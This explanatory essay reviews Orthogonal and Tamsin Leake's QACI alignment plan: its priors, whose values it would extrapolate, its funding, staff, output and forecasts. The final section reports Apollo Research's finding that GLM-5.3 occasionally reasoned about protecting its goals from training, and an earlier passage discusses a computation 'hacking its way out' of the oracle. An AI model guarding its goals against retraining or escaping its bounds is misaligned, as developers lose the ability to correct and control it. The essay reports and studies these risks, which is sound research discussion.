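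The epistemic state prior (ESP) replaces the programs with the user's beliefs. The user writes claims inside marked passages, and the AI estimates how strongly the user believes other statements. If a user claims that every number ending in 0 is even and that their house number ends in 0, the AI can infer, without simulating a street, that the user believes the house number is even. If the hypotheses are sets of beliefs instead of running universes, aliens can't evolve inside them.

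Real people aren't perfectly logical, so the AI has to model the user's beliefs as fairly, but not completely, coherent. If it modelled them as completely coherent, it would assume that anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic already knows every theorem. Leake suggested a few simple rules that the user's beliefs always obey, along with weaker pressures towards consistency. Other parts of the prior estimate how much information the user's beliefs contain and how much they change in a second. These estimates limit the size of a hypothesis, as a simplicity prior does, without measuring program length.

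Leake described the mathematics as "mostly pseudomath" and did not know how to balance several of these pressures sensibly. Leake also suspected that one ingredient, a distribution over rules of inference weighted by their complexity, might just be programs weighted by length "with extra steps". If so, the malign hypotheses could return. The chatbot also relies on what Leake calls a "magical" oracle, which optimizes only the score it is given.

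A commenter also worried that the user might make a fundamental mistake that nobody notices, and asked whether the prior would collapse if the user had poor judgment about an important part of logic or made only claims with little connection to reality. Leake responded to the comment's point about worst cases instead. Some mistakes should be fairly harmless. The AI is trying to predict the user, so a user's false belief about geography belongs in the prediction, and the long reflection can correct it. False beliefs about oneself are more dangerous. If a user sincerely claims to be immune to flattery and isn't, the AI may predict the reflections of a person who doesn't exist. To prevent this, the user's behavior would have to outweigh the user's claims, and Leake did not know how to balance conflicting constraints.

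Leake and the critics mostly agreed about malign priors, which Leake called "a strong crux" of designing a goal. Some work also went into a second version of QACI, which would have dropped the blob and identified the user as whoever interacts with the AI's computer, but Leake considers ESP to have superseded it. The original formalization still has only partial defenses against malign priors, and ESP is too incomplete for anyone to test whether it would do better.

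### Whose reflection, and could anyone trust it?

A commenter on *The formal goal is a pointer* raised a question that would remain even if the mathematics found the right person. The commenter gave two examples. Mao Zedong's policies caused a famine that killed tens of millions. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency executive and prominent donor to altruistic causes, ran an exchange that collapsed in 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud. The commenter thought these men might have had the wrong values, or might have had good values but made mistakes that more intelligence or time to think would have prevented, and asked how QACI would deal with each possibility.

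The post's author was 60% confident that both men, and nearly everybody else, would arrive at much the same values if they were rational enough. If they wouldn't, the author argued, the only surefire solution was to be the person whose values the AI extrapolates. The author added that, luckily, the likely candidates were alignment researchers, who tend to have altruistic values. The commenter replied that people could have said the same of Bankman-Fried before the disaster.

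The author would still have been "pretty comfortable" with an AI that pursued Bankman-Fried's extrapolated values, but the commenter wasn't comfortable even with one that pursued the commenter's own. The commenter argued that someone with power over the universe may not keep the values they had in ordinary society, and that the young, idealistic Mao should not have trusted the man he became. People can also be wrong about what they want. For example, a devout churchgoer might use a superintelligent assistant to protect their faith from doubt. The commenter would rather point the AI at a social process that most people could justifiably trust, once people better understood how to do philosophy and reason in groups.

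Leake has answered similar worries by arguing that extrapolating the values of one person or a small group, as QACI and ESP do, is enough if those people want everyone's values satisfied. They can defer to others during the reflection, or invent a better procedure and hand over to it, so they could set up the commenter's social process themselves. On the worry that power might change them, Leake wondered how many apparently idealistic leaders had only been pretending. A person who really might change could use the reflection to design a better reflection process, which would be more likely to preserve their initial values. That would leave the problem of finding somebody smart and reasonable whose goals are unlikely to drift, which Leake considered much smaller than the original problem.

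QACI's structure gives some support to this. Mao changed over decades, whereas every interval starts with the same person at the same moment, and only the notes carry over. But the notes can drift too. If each week had a 1 in 1,000 chance (an invented number) of an error that no later version catches, a chain of 5,200 weeks would have about a 0.6% chance of avoiding all such errors. At 1 in 10,000, also invented, it would have about a 59% chance. Parallel chains could check one another, although every checker would be the same person with the same blind spots. A person's conclusions may also depend on their mood when they heard each argument, which is an old objection to extrapolated volition. Two chains that start with slightly different notes might end with different values.

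*Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, a post about coherent extrapolated volition rather than QACI, is more optimistic. It argues that much of what looks like evil in dictators comes from the need to stay in power, which forces them to buy off cronies and crush rivals whatever they would prefer. A Putin who no longer had to hold on to power might want different things. A commenter thought that this overestimates people's interest in deep reflection and their ability to do it. QACI doesn't need everyone to have that interest and ability, because its designers can choose the person. But they have to recognize the right person in advance, and Bankman-Fried's reputation before 2022 is a good reason to doubt that they could.

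Even a well-chosen person could make a fatal mistake with QACI's mathematical oracle. Adele Lopez asked what would stop a large computation from turning into an optimizer that tries to "hack its way out" into the real QACI. Leake, in *All of Tamsin Leake's Comments + Replies*, conceded that nothing fundamentally would, and that "the user has to be careful what computation they invoke". Lopez thought this was a big part of what solving alignment would mean. Leake then suggested that the user could avoid large computations altogether, or wait until the imagined researchers had either proved them safe or slowly and carefully built a corrigible AI.

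Never using the capability would resolve Lopez's question, since the person could still think, write notes and do ordinary calculations. But it would also remove one of QACI's attractions, the use of powerful computation. A long reflection would then take many more weeks of unaided human thought, and the notes could go wrong in any of them.

### Who builds the AI?

Orthogonal never published a design for the AI that would pursue the goal. One of carado's early readers thought a goal that really led to a good future would be concrete progress, but added that nobody can train an AI to have an arbitrary goal. Another complained that clever schemes have too many moving parts and that an intelligent adversary can exploit every assumption. carado would have loved a plan with few moving parts but did not expect to find one.

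The gap came up again in the comments under *The formal goal is a pointer*. The commenter who had asked about Mao also asked how reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, fitted into QACI. The author had "no idea" how Leake planned to train the AI, but expected something closer to reinforcement learning than to learning from labeled examples. The training method mattered to the argument about values because the author had claimed that an AI would have no reason to deceive itself the way humans do. The commenter pointed out that developers already punish AI systems for saying things the developers dislike, and may in future punish them for their thoughts. Whether an AI learns to deceive itself depends on how people train it, so without a training design the author had little basis for confidence in the claim.

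Another participant replied by citing Orthogonal's own distinction between the goal and the machine that pursues it. They added that an AI able to guess correctly about simulated universes could also guess correctly about nanotechnology designs, so publishing instructions for building such an AI would be dangerous.

The division is a reasonable way to organize research, but its two halves are not fully separate. The formalization needs a hash that people can compute and the AI can't, so whether the goal works depends partly on what the AI can do. The plan also needs an AI that can estimate scores accurately before it takes its one action, and readers can't judge whether that is feasible without knowing how the AI learns.

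## What Orthogonal produced and what became of it

Leake published Orthogonal's founding post on April 19, 2023. On LessWrong's *agent foundations* page, it has 217 points, well above the posts listed around it, but only four comments. One of them is a notice about a prediction market on whether the post would reach the top fifty in the site's annual review.

The other three comments, under Orthogonal's post, are friendly. One reader regretted the lack of comments and thought people stayed away because the posts seemed to demand a sophisticated reply to their technical content. This reader had no such reply either, but thought Leake's earlier posts were good enough to show that the work deserved funding. Another had at first dismissed Orthogonal as too similar to MIRI and likely to reach the same dead end. After reading the more important posts, this commenter was "more confused" and still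 gave Orthogonal "a pretty low chance of making a difference", but donated $15,000 because enough of the ideas were unique. Leake also expected the plan to fail in most cases.

### Money

Before Orthogonal existed, the Long-Term Future Fund awarded Leake a $30,000 stipend for six months of independent research on formal alignment and agent foundations, a rate of $60,000 a year. The fund made the decision in February 2023, according to its *April 2023* (2023) grant report. In April 2023 it awarded Kosoy $100,000 for two years, and in September 2022 it had given John Wentworth, another alignment theorist, $180,000 for one year.

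Much larger sums came in the second half of 2023 from two grant programs that considered applications at the same time. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was the largest funder of both. Lightspeed Grants recommended $493,000 for Orthogonal in two installments, $438,000 and then $55,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) awarded a $275,000 "speculation grant", which it commits before a round of decisions has finished. According to the Fund's notes, this award replaced Lightspeed's second installment, so the funders meant Orthogonal to have $438,000 plus $275,000, or $713,000. That was about 3% of the $21.29 million that the Fund expected the combined round to distribute.

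The $493,000 was the largest Lightspeed recommendation in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table, ahead of $472,577 for FAR AI, another safety non-profit. The Fund explains that its process favors projects that at least one adviser is excited about and that the results do not represent average opinion, so the ranking does not show that the advisers generally thought Orthogonal was the best project. The table also includes a recommendation of $0 from the Fund's ordinary process, but this need not count against Orthogonal, because the Fund took Lightspeed's decisions into account to avoid giving applicants too much.

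*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), a catalogue of active research programs, makes Orthogonal's funding look far smaller than it was. Its entry for QACI lists $55,000 of publicly announced funding for 2023–24 and names the Survival and Flourishing Fund as the funder. This equals Lightspeed's second installment, the only part of the money that the speculation grant replaced. The compilers probably took the figure from there and left out the rest. The funders intended to give 13 times the listed amount.

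The grants for Orthogonal went to a charity, Ashgro Inc, which also received money for Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks develop during training. Ashgro also hosts Orthogonal for online donations. On the undated donation page, below Leake's founding text, a donor, Nicholas Kross, calls Orthogonal "the best AI alignment group active right now" and vouches for its members from personal experience.

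Funders remained interested in the field afterwards. In its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $37,000 from Tallinn and $166,000 from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz for technical research at the Agent Foundations Field Network.

### Staff and the fellowship

According to the founding post, several researchers intended to work full time, but very few names appear in Orthogonal's published work. Leake credits Persson as co-author of the formalization post and thanks someone who goes by mesaoptimizer for helping put it together. Leake's undated Alignment Forum profile uses the title "co-founder and head of research", so there was presumably at least one other founder.

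At the end of 2024, the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* again named only Leake and Persson and estimated the staff at between one and ten full-time workers. The review uses that range for many small groups, so it doesn't show whether anyone else worked there.

Leake had promised a fellowship only if Orthogonal could afford one. None of the six posts on Leake's LessWrong page announces a fellowship or reports on one, and there is no other sign that it took place. Lack of money is not an obvious explanation, since $713,000 would have paid for almost 12 years of one researcher's time at the yearly rate of Leake's earlier stipend, before taxes and overheads. Orthogonal may have wanted to spend the money on longer contracts, or may not have found suitable people.

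Even so, Orthogonal was small by the standards of 2026. Sequent, a theory-led alignment non-profit that launched in June of that year, aims to employ 40 to 80 people. If Sequent paid each of them only Leake's stipend, which is surely too low, Orthogonal's $713,000 would cover 40 staff for less than four months and 80 for less than two. Orthogonal's record on formal goals is that of a very small group, and a larger one might have filled in more of the missing definitions.

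### Publications

Most of the posts on Leake's LessWrong page come from the organization's first year. The first three are the founding post, the theory of change and the formalization, all from 2023. The next two are more about strategy than mathematics. One argues that the future depends almost entirely on which of two engineering problems people solve, and hardly at all on power, economics or politics. The other describes a hypothetical race between Alice and Bob, the heads of rival AI companies, to build a superintelligence that would take over the universe and satisfy their own values. The sixth is the 2024 post on priors.

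This list is incomplete. Orthogonal published its research mainly on its own website and discussed it on a Discord server, according to *the QACI alignment plan table of contents*. That index groups posts under headings that include blob location, long reflection, metaethics, and how a formally aligned AI would run over time. Leake wrote some of the posts before founding Orthogonal. She also removed some posts from public listings over concerns that people were being careless about exfohazards, so outsiders can't easily tell whether Orthogonal did little in a given year or kept its work private.

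The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists only one 2024 output for Orthogonal, the post on priors. For Kosoy's program, with an estimated three full-time workers, it lists four pieces of research and a set of introductory lectures. The comparison is rough because the compilers used only public information, spent about an hour on each entry, were not specialists in most of the work, and chose "some outputs" without trying to count them all.

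Their hurry probably explains why they wrote "none found" under critiques in the entry. By then, readers had been disputing Leake's plan in comment threads for more than a year, over the malign prior and the missing AI, among other things. Someone with only an hour to spend could easily have missed those threads. The "none found" is better evidence that QACI received little attention outside them than that it had stood up well to criticism.

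The following year's edition, by Arb Research, covers November 30, 2024 to November 30, 2025 and lists no outputs for QACI. It still covers theoretical work, with ten outputs for general agent foundations and six for Kosoy's program. The compilers removed programs with no public output that year from the main list, whether or not people were still working on them, and they caution that omitting a paper or researcher "is not strong negative evidence about their relevance". QACI's absence suggests that Orthogonal published little or nothing on it in those twelve months, but does not show that the work had stopped.

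### Whether Orthogonal is still active

Neither Leake nor anyone else at Orthogonal appears to have said publicly that the organization has closed, paused or moved on to other work. The last dated signs of activity are from 2024, when Leake published the post on priors and the survey at the end of the year listed QACI as an active program. Leake's Alignment Forum profile still describes the job at Orthogonal in the present tense, but the profile is undated and people often leave such profiles unchanged for years, so it can't establish that the organization is active in late 2026.

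In undated comments, Leake shows some interest in slowing AI down alongside the research, though without announcing new work. In one, Leake recommends giving money to groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, over investing in the chipmaker Nvidia. In another, Leake hopes that persuading just the current heads of the major AI companies might gain most of the time available. Leake had argued in the case for Orthogonal that governance could delay the danger by a few years at most. Someone who holds that view and expects powerful AI soon could still want those years, especially to finish a research program.

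Other comments on the same profile suggest unfinished projects. Leake mentions working on a post about survival as evidence, "with actual math", and says it's unclear when it will be done.

### Two forecasts

Orthogonal expected "significant progress on ambitious alignment" within "months to years". More than three and a half years had passed by December 2026. The forecast has no final date and does not define significant progress, so strictly speaking nobody can refute it.

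On a generous reading, the post's promise of progress came true in the first year. Before 2023, QACI was mostly an idea with sketches, and by the end of that year it had a formalization that fitted together, though several of its functions were still placeholders. But the post promised progress on *ambitious* alignment, the kind that would hold for a superintelligence, and the evidence for that is much weaker. By 2024 Leake was looking for a different kind of prior to base the goal on and had only a tentative outline of one, and Orthogonal had published no design for the AI. Finding a serious flaw in one's own plan is a kind of progress, and theoretical research often consists of little else for long periods, but it is hard to believe that the donors of April 2023 took the promise to mean this.

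The other claim is that the notion of a goal barely applied to the language models of 2023. Leake could be right about those models even if the claim is false of later ones, but Orthogonal's strategy depended on it staying roughly true of whatever the large companies were building while the research went on.

Leake's argument from survival weakens tests of this kind but still allows the behavior of existing systems to count as evidence. In an undated comment, Leake agrees that it is wrong to make "no update at all" and holds only that survivors should update less than they otherwise would.

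That behavior has changed a great deal. In November 2026 METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported that public models could complete tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The tasks were hard, had checkable answers and mostly involved software. To work through a job of that size, a program has to keep track of its objective, notice when an approach has failed and try something else. Such a model has the goal of finishing the job in the same ordinary sense that a chess program has the goal of winning.

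METR's time horizon measures ability, so a model with a horizon of 27 hours might still have no lasting goal. People set the tasks, and a model could excel at them while pursuing whatever objective the next user supplies.

In October 2026, Apollo Research, a laboratory that studies deception and related risks in AI, reported something closer to Leake's concern. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. To protect a goal from training, a system has to represent the goal, expect that training could change it and treat that change as a reason to act differently. If GLM-5.3 was doing this, the notion of a goal applies to it rather well.

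But the model did this only occasionally, and written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what causes a model's behavior. Apollo's finding does not establish that GLM-5.3 has one consistent goal across situations, or that it would defend a goal its developers didn't share.

Given both results, "barely applies" is a poor description of the models of late 2026, though they are still some way short of strong coherent agents. The results give some support to Leake's warning that the same technology could produce such an agent without anyone intending it. They give less support to Leake's remedy, because if training already produces systems with something like goals, then studying and changing those goals is a more reasonable project than it looked in 2023, and researchers can do it on existing models.
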